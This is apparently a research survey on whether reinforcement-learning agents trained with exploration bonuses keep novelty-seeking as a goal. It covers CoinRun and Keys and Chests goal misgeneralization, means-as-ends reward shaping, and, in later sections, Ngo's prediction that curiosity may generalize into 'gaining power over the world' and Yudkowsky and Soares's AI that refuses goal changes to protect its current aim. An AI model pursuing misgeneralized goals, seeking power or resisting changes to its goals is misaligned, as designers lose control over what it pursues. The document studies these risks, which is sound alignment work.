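Q(s, a) + c·√(ln t / N(s, a))

where t is the total number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus affected only the choice of action. The Q values themselves came from task reward alone.

Both kinds of agent learned the best route from the usual start. From the new corner, the ε-greedy agents did much worse and varied widely, even at their best setting, which made 90% of their actions random. The agents with the bonus reliably found the best route in 100 runs. At their best setting, c = 45, an action tried 100 times still had a bonus of about 14 after 10,000 steps, seven times the reward for reaching the goal.

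Here, the agent kept the knowledge it gained from exploring. Once trained, it chose the action with the highest Q value, with no bonus added, and the Q values themselves had never included a bonus. Moving the starting position is a good test of this knowledge, because an agent that had learned only the usual route would not have learned how to act from the new one.

Jiang and colleagues then applied the idea to neural networks. Their method, EDE, trains several value estimates and favors actions for which the estimates differ. They tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, and measured scores across the full range of levels. EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. This result is less clear-cut than the grid result, because better exploration also helps an agent learn the training levels.

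### Breaking a false link

Exploration can also help in places the agent could never have visited in training. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cross-shaped world whose goal is at the center. In each of four training tasks, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background has a different color. An agent that follows only the best routes can therefore choose its action by color. An agent trained with PPO, an on-policy method, solved all four tasks but often failed when the background had a new color.

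Explore-Go begins each training episode with an exploration phase of random length. The main agent takes over where the explorer stops and trains only on what happens afterward. In the cross, the explorer took up to eight random actions, so the main agent saw each color in many positions and could no longer rely on color. The agent did significantly better on new colors across 100 runs.

In a larger test on Procgen, the explorer was a separate policy trained on an RND bonus. The bonus could affect the main agent only by changing where it started. There was no clear difference in 11 of the 16 games, a possible improvement in three and a possible loss in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their explorer was too weak to reach interesting new starting points.

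Explore-Go did better in later experiments. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) used a grid of four rooms, with 200 layouts for training and 200 for testing. Every test layout had a combination of doorways and goal position that never occurred in training. Explore-Go raised test scores for both PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, when the explorers used a count-based bonus. It also helped in a first-person 3D maze, where the explorer used E3B. The comparisons counted the explorer's steps toward the training total, so the main agent improved despite training on less data.

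Raising the weight on DQN's own exploration bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 made the agent cover more of the possible states, but its values did not become more accurate and its test scores were lower than with Explore-Go. The likely problem, as in the tandem experiments, is a lack of data on the actions that the task policy would choose. With Explore-Go, the main agent takes over wherever the explorer stops, so it learns the value of the actions it chooses.

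The main agent learned about more situations, which kept it from forming a color-based habit in the cross. A new background color tests for that habit directly. But most of the evidence comes from tasks where the agent only has to reach a place.

### Habits that form when the routes narrow

An agent can also lose knowledge it gained during exploration. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) study this in a maze where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same color. The right goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent can remember the signal, but if it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it no longer needs to, because it can choose the right goal from its position alone.

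Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. The agent's policy creates a correlation, here between position and the correct goal, that fails when the agent leaves its usual routes. To test for it, they added a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. PPO agents at first improved in both the original maze and the icy one, but their scores in the icy maze fell once the agents settled on fixed routes.

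In a second test, the researchers changed the remembered signal from green to purple, left everything else the same, and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong influence near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps it no longer had any influence there, though it still affected the agent's actions at the start.

Broader experience prevented the loss. DQN, which replays old experience, still did well on the ice long after it had found the best routes when its buffer held 100,000 steps. With a buffer of 10,000 steps, it got worse because recent, nearly identical routes had replaced the early ones. Keeping 10% of its actions random prevented this decline even with the small buffer. Random actions also prevented the loss in PPO in this maze, but not in another maze where the agent had to fetch a key.

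These experiments didn't use intrinsic rewards, but they suggest a drawback to letting a bonus fade. As the bonus disappears, a single policy follows fewer routes, and further training can erase what it learned from exploring. A separate task policy is partly protected from this loss as long as its explorer keeps supplying varied experience.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that the way a program calculates its updates also matters. In the key task, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. Suppose its network looks only at the agent's position. Next to the door, moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the program weights updates by these values, arriving without the key produces no update at all, because the weight is zero. Weighting by advantages instead gives these figures:

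| Probability of taking the best action | Arrivals with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the policy improves, the common case affects the network less and the rare failure affects it more. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in altered versions of all three test mazes, while agents trained on the raw values did poorly. But most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes this effect. Suau thinks this rescaling is why the earlier PPO agents failed, and agents trained with it did fail in the key task. He draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

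### Keeping the weights and discarding the data

Explore-Go never makes the explorer's weights part of the main agent, whereas pretraining on intrinsic reward keeps the weights and discards the data. The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) tests this kind of pretraining on three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. An agent first controls one of them for up to two million steps with only an intrinsic reward. The program then empties the replay buffer, keeps the policy and value networks, and trains them on task reward for 100,000 steps. The 12 tasks include running, jumping and reaching for a target.

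Laskin and colleagues compared eight intrinsic rewards for pretraining, including ICM and RND, with ten runs of each. On a scale where 100% meant matching an agent trained on the task itself for two million steps, the best methods reached 40% to 70%. When agents received exact positions and speeds, most kinds of pretraining did about as well as starting from random weights. Pretraining helped more when agents received images, which suggests that much of what carried over was knowledge of how to interpret images.

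In 9 of 18 comparisons, scores stayed flat or fell with longer pretraining. One possible reason is that the agents were still drawn to novelty. The value network starts the second phase with estimates of intrinsic return, and training on the task has to correct them. The networks may also have become harder to train. The benchmark measures only how well an agent does on the new task, so its scores can't distinguish these explanations.

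Results have since improved a great deal. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores on the image version. It also notes that the environment barely changes between the two phases, which makes it easier for an agent to reuse a model of how the environment works. In *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy pretrained with a diffusion model, a type of network often used to generate images, clearly outperformed RND and other exploration methods after training on the tasks.

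A skill such as balancing should help with several tasks for the same body, including tasks where novelty doesn't help. An experiment could test knowledge of images separately by keeping only the layers that process them and starting the rest of the policy from random weights. If the advantage remained, it would not depend on any behavior learned in pretraining.

### When early training does lasting damage

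Early experience can also leave a network less able to learn. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let an agent collect 100 steps of experience with a four-legged robot, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. The agent then trained normally but had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. They named this the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning.

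Another experiment separated the effect of the data from that of the weights. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly, but when the researchers gave its recorded experience to an agent with fresh networks, the second agent quickly learned to do well. The first agent had collected adequate data but could not learn from it.

Their remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights while keeping the replay buffer. This raised the average of the middle half of scores from 0.38 to 0.48 on 26 Atari games with little training data, and from 501 to 656 for soft actor-critic on a set of control tasks. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful, so the benefit of resetting the weights depended on keeping the old experience.

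No intrinsic reward was involved here either, but exploration bonuses are usually largest at the start of training, when this kind of damage would begin. Resetting the weights after the bonus ends would help check for it. If an agent's odd behavior disappears after a reset and does not return when the agent retrains on the same data, the behavior came from the old weights rather than the data.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) repeats the experiment with heavy early training and focuses on value estimates that grow out of control. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent work has moved away from early overfitting toward measurable causes in the network, such as unresponsive units and overly large weights. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous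 Control* (2025) still describes the problem as overfitting to earlier experience. If the newer explanations are right, the lasting effect is a reduced ability to learn, rather than a habit or preference.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) applies the idea to language models that learn from checkable answers, where the early experience is pretraining on text. Pretrained models represent common kinds of examples well and rare ones badly, and under some conditions reinforcement learning changes these representations very little, so hard or rare examples remain underexplored. The paper demonstrates this with a small image-classification task and hypothesizes that it also limits which problems a language model can learn to solve.

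### Testing for a leftover preference

A researcher can test whether an agent prefers novelty by giving it a choice between two doors that lead to the same task reward, one through a familiar room and the other through a room the agent has never seen. The researcher randomly swaps which door leads to which room. An agent that keeps choosing the new room, whichever door leads to it, prefers novelty.

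The test also needs a third room that gave the agent a large bonus early in training but is now familiar. Most finished policies contain no record of how often the agent has visited a place. Training on a bonus may therefore have taught the agent to head for the particular rooms that once gave large bonuses, rather than for new rooms in general. An agent that chooses the old bonus room over both of the others has kept a habit of going to that room.

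To find out why agents prefer new rooms, researchers could train four groups of agents. Two groups would learn from the experience of an explorer with a bonus, and two from the experience of an explorer without one. Within each pair, one group's updates would include the bonus and the other's would use task reward alone. If only the agents with the bonus in their updates preferred new rooms, the preference would come from the bonus itself. If agents trained on task reward alone also preferred them, the preference would come from the experience, perhaps because new rooms had often contained task rewards.

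Further training on the task wouldn't necessarily remove such a preference. When both doors lead to the same task return, both choices have a task advantage of zero, so a method that adjusts the policy directly doesn't, on average, make either one less likely.

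## What goals the agent ends up pursuing

An agent's preference for new rooms matters most when the agent gives up task reward to satisfy it. Novelty is then a terminal goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so serves another goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with a chess player who cares about protecting her queen only insofar as it helps her win. Curiosity can be either kind of goal. A lost driver studies a map to get home, while someone else may study the same map for pleasure.

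On the usual account of intrinsic reward, a task policy can be curious only in the way the lost driver is. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Training gives a policy the goals that its reward favors.
2. The task policy's reward contains no novelty.
3. If the policy learns to seek novelty because this helps with the task, it goes on treating novelty as a means.

It would follow that the finished policy doesn't seek novelty for its own sake. But each premise is false in some cases.

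### A reward is not yet a goal

Reward affects a policy only through the updates it causes. Alex Turner builds on this fact in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a person rewards a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may never have represented the reward itself, so there is no particular reason to expect it to value the reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward to doing the task when it can't do both. He doubts that training will usually produce such agents.

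Turner argues that although training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, a policy that heads for red objects scores as well as one that heads for the goal. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but humans mostly pursue other things.

Turner limits the argument to methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly, and he accepts that an agent may come to value reward to some degree, as some people seem to. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm finds the best policy for its reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything. An agent in the real world that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

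If Turner is right, what a reward was given for is a poor guide to what a policy does in situations that training didn't cover. An agent trained on a novelty bonus may have learned to open doors without valuing novelty, and one trained on task reward alone may have learned to seek new places if it usually found the reward there.

### The coin and the wall

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed experimentally that a policy can pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles,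 but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one the training reward was meant to teach. To distinguish this from ordinary incompetence, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a policy with no goal. In a small grid, one policy reliably went to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. For another policy, which got stuck when the researchers moved its starting point, that probability was about 7%. The method needs a list of possible goals, which is hard to draw up for a complex environment.

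In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for getting coins, but its value function learned to associate the end wall with reward, and its policy learned to move right. The value function gave high estimates near the wall, and a coin in the picture made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

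An agent that runs to the right will collect some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored it. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin much less often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Agents needed more variation in a maze with cheese in the upper right corner. They kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large region.

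The case closest to curiosity is the game Keys and Chests. Agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

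*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why greater ability may not correct an agent's goals. Suppose an agent plans with two learned models, one of how the world works and one of which outcomes are good. Exploration improves the model of the world, but if the model of good outcomes is wrong, the agent will then plan more competently for the wrong outcome.

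### Levels that tell two goals apart

A little variety in the training levels may not be enough to teach a policy the right goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if a policy can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there while doing badly at the right one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score may well end with that policy. If nearly all the levels it encounters in deployment are distinguishing, it can fail nearly every time.

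Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return the policy gets. A second program, the adversary, searches for the levels with the highest regret. If a mouse runs to the corner of a maze whether or not the cheese is there, the adversary supplies mazes with the cheese somewhere else. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its return is within ε of the best for any mixture of the levels the adversary could have chosen.

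The experiments used three small environments, including a version of Keys and Chests. In Keys and Chests and the maze with cheese in the corner, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which edits levels and is given the true best return for each, learned the right goal in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

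Usually nobody knows the best possible return, so a program has to estimate it from the best return the agent has had so far. In Keys and Chests, an agent seldom does well by chance in a level with few chests, so the estimated regret was unreliable and the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary random training. This is the exploration problem again, since the estimate can't reflect a higher return until the agent has achieved it.

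The method also assumes that designers can train on distinguishing levels and that the task reward is correct on them. For an agent that may have learned to seek novelty, a distinguishing level would have a new room that contains nothing useful. Designers can build many such levels, but unless the adversary can generate them itself, designers must first think of novelty as a possible wrong goal.

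### Rewards that do contain novelty

When one policy learns from the combined intrinsic and extrinsic reward, its reward includes a novelty bonus, so the premise that it contains no novelty is clearly false. It is less obvious what happens when training starts with the bonus and later removes it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar sequence without any novelty reward. They trained agents to find one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross. Most agents then trained for a second stage of equal length, usually with a different kind of object. Afterward, each of the 108 agents had to choose between two objects in mazes unlike its training mazes, 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects.

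The choices were surprisingly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent reaches the higher-scoring object first. A difference of 1 predicts 73% of the time. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although no agent had to choose between objects in training.

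After the second stage, agents also still valued the colors and shapes from the first, even when the second object had neither. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the second object's new feature much less. As a result, reversing the order of the stages could leave an agent with quite different preferences.

A policy can therefore keep a goal after the reward for it has stopped. The second stage of training didn't discourage these agents' old preference because the old object never appeared in it. Similarly, if an agent trains on a novelty bonus and then on task reward alone, the second stage doesn't discourage a preference for novelty wherever the task offers no choice between the familiar and the new. But novelty, unlike color or shape, isn't a fixed property of an object, so an agent that loses its bonus might keep a preference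 for particular rooms, or for doors, instead of for whatever is new.

A reward for novelty can also become part of the task reward itself. Developers often train a reward function on people's choices between short recordings of an agent. Van Roy gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either recording, a person will still prefer the one in which it gets closer. The usual method assumes that people compare only the reward earned within each recording, so the learned function rewards getting closer for its own sake. If people favor recordings in which an agent investigates, because investigating usually pays off, the learned function could likewise reward investigation for its own sake.

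### A small reward for a means

Even a small reward for a useful means can do a lot of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give an example with three states in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε per step. When it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M. From the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

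Take ε = 0.01 and M = 100. A full round trip lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting in the common state, and earns 99. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the instrumental goal is on the way to the terminal one, changes its reward from −1 to M/20, which is 5:

| Policy | True reward per step | Altered reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making the round trip | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay | −1 | 5 |

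The best policy under the altered reward stays at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. This happens because leaving the common state takes so long, even though the altered reward is still twenty times as large for the terminal goal. If leaving took fewer than 19 steps on average, the round trip would be the better policy under both rewards.

Marklund and colleagues generalize this with a formula for confusing means and ends:

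r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

Here r is the true reward and V\* is the value of each state, which counts the reward the agent can expect later. A β of 0 leaves the reward unchanged. With β = 0.05, the instrumental goal in the example has an altered reward r̂ of about 3.9, and the agent again stays there. For any fixed β above 0, however small, the best policy for r̂ is provably the worst one for r once M is large enough and ε small enough.

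The theorem covers only these three states. Marklund and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever an agent can't often revisit the most rewarding states but can easily revisit the low-reward states that lead to them. They cite an agent trained to play Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from human feedback. It climbed the ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

An exploration bonus rewards a means to the task rather than the task itself. If the bonus never fades, the agent can keep pursuing that means at the expense of the task. For example, it may keep watching a noisy TV because the unpredictable images keep earning it the bonus.

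### When a means becomes an end

A policy that learns to seek novelty because it helps with the task may keep seeking it when it no longer helps. The agents in Keys and Chests are evidence for this. They learned to collect keys even though they were never rewarded for them and, in training, keys were useful only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened because keys gave a more frequent signal than chests. No training level contained a useless key, so the agents never learned to check whether they still needed one. An agent that had always found its task reward in new rooms would be in much the same position.

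In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo defines values as what an agent finds desirable in itself, and strategies as ways of getting it that the agent will typically drop when they stop working, though he doubts that the two can be cleanly separated. He predicts that early in training, highly capable AI systems will acquire values closely connected to the strategies that earned them reward, including curiosity and gaining access to more tools. He worries most that a system will then come to see several of its values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, curiosity and gaining access to tools might both turn into "gaining power over the world".

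Ngo offers this as a prediction, without experimental evidence. He also describes an opposite process, in which further training narrows a broad value to the part that still earns reward. For example, an agent that values discovery in general might end up valuing only one kind if it is then trained only on tasks that reward that kind.

### Curiosity by calculation

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a very capable AI will probably not be curious for curiosity's sake. They are answering people who hope that any superintelligence would share human values such as curiosity, and who reason that a mind with no interest in the unknown would never learn enough to be dangerous.

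Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a capable mind has to investigate things, but not that it has to enjoy doing so. It can estimate the value of information and investigate when that is worth the effort. They argue that it can also allow for discoveries whose value no one could have estimated, such as treasure that a curious person finds by digging at an odd patch of ground for no particular reason. It can learn from experience how often such hunches lead to something valuable. For example, it might always look into strange squawking noises but dig up discolored ground only when digging is easy.

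They add that human curiosity is a rather poor guide to useful knowledge. People were satisfied for a long time with the explanation that Thor throws lightning when he is angry, and students who learn how lightning works are often bored by the mathematics.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without curiosity wouldn't necessarily choose to acquire it. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to make titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it became curious, it would be glad of it, but also that it would spend some of its resources on satisfying its curiosity and so make fewer cubes. It judges the change by its current goal, so it has reason to refuse. They compare becoming curious to taking a drug that would make you feel delighted whenever you opened a car door. You already open car doors when you need to, and the drug wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries.

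An agent without an intrinsic drive to explore would also stop exploring once exploring no longer served its goals. In another example, a superintelligence that wants only tasty cheesecake uses up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe. It then makes the best one over and over until the end of time, unbothered by knowing that a human would find this boring.

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure we value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave us, and a set of behaviors that help figure out the world. An effective AI will need the behaviors, but it won't necessarily value them as we do.

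This seems right, and it refutes the claim that intelligence requires a love of discovery. It is weaker as a prediction about trained agents, because training may leave an agent with a drive it doesn't need. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They still consider pure calculation the most likely outcome, but they are more confident that any drive an AI did have would differ from human curiosity.

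Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI that starts out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. But the reasoning about titanium cubes seems to imply that an agent would keep a drive it already has. An agent that values discovery for its own sake can predict that it would make fewer useless discoveries after the replacement, which would be a loss by its present goals. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they expect the replacement only in AIs that have no other reason to prefer the drive. So we can't tell from the argument what would happen to curiosity that training has made a terminal goal.

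### The case from human motivation

Some writers on AI take the other side, arguing from psychology that intrinsic rewards may come to matter to advanced agents as much as external ones, or more, and that this would be a sign of general intelligence. Edward Tolman wrote in 1948 about rats that had wandered through a maze without any reward. Once food was added, they did better than rats that had found food there from the start. In 1971 Edward Deci reported that people who had been paid to solve puzzles were less inclined to continue in their free time. He and Richard Ryan later developed self-determination theory, which holds that people have innate needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others.

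The last step is the easiest to reject, because a grid-world program with a visit-count bonus is driven by intrinsic reward but isn't generally intelligent. It also isn't clear that human curiosity is unconnected with external reward, since knowing where food and danger are is useful later.

Humans are also a poor comparison for a task policy that never received the exploration bonus. People keep learning throughout their lives, and their brains keep rewarding discovery, so if they resemble any artificial agent, it is one whose bonus is still active. Such an agent does seek novelty, but the dispute is about whether the task policy does too. Human evolution does show that when one process shapes the rewards another learns from, the learner can come to value a means as an end. Curiosity served genetic fitness, but curious people value it for its own sake.

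A commenter on Soares's post argues that animals need curiosity because of limits that machines don't share. A kitten has to play to learn to hunt, since no one can copy a trained cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with the trained network and adapt to its new body in seconds or minutes. A large group of robots that pooled their experience might explore best if each pursued a single hypothesis until it succeeded or was destroyed, which looks like the opposite of curiosity. On this view, an optimal explorer may appear curious but places "zero intrinsic value on information".

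Another commenter replies that a superintelligence could get all of this by planning, but an agent must first become superintelligent. A curiosity drive adds to the reward signal and lets an agent improve its models and abilities through free play, so the commenter expects powerful minds to have such drives by default. The sparse-reward experiments support the claim that curiosity helps an agent become capable, since many agents learned nothing without a bonus. They don't show that the agent has to keep the drive afterward, and designers who train a separate task policy assume that it doesn't.

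### A useless room

Suppose an agent stands at the start of the familiar three-step corridor, which is worth 8.1 with γ = 0.9. A door beside the corridor leads to a room the agent has never entered. The agent has a map that marks the rooms it has already visited. Going in and coming back takes two steps, which reduces the value of the corridor to 0.81 × 8.1 = 6.56. The room is empty, and knowing what it looks like will never help with the task, so the detour is a net loss of 1.54.

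Three agents face this choice. The first was trained on the combined reward, which still includes a bonus of 2 for the first visit to any room. The second is a task policy that never received a bonus, but one in five new rooms in its training held a task reward of 10, so new rooms gave an average task reward of 2. The third is an ideal planner that pursues only task reward and knows that the room is empty.

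| Agent | Estimate for the corridor | Estimate for the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a live bonus | 8.1 | 2 + 6.56 = 8.56 | Enters |
| Task policy | 8.1 | 2 + 6.56 = 8.56 | Enters |
| Ideal planner | 8.1 | 6.56 | Walks on |

The task policy and the agent with the bonus make the same choice based on the same numbers, so watching them go through the door can't show whether either one values novelty. To find out, a researcher could mark the door with a sign that both agents have already learned, from empty chests, means "nothing inside".

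The agent with the bonus still enters the room, because the room is still new and the estimate is still 8.56. It gives up 1.54 of task return for novelty alone, so novelty is one of its terminal goals, as far as behavior can show. It enters even if the researcher stops training and turns off the bonus just before the test, because the estimate is stored in its weights.

The task policy should now estimate the detour at 6.56 and walk on. If it does, seeking new rooms was instrumental, and its earlier visit was a reasonable mistake about this room. If it goes in despite the sign, it is behaving like the agents that collected useless keys, and seeking new rooms has become a goal of its own, even though novelty was never rewarded. Further training with empty rooms would work against that habit because each visit would lower task return, whereas choosing between two doors that lead to the same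 reward does not.

The ideal planner walks on whether or not the sign is there. If it hadn't known what was in the room, it would have gone in whenever the chance of finding a reward of 10 was above 15.4%. In an unfamiliar building, it might open more doors than either of the other agents, even though it places no value on novelty.
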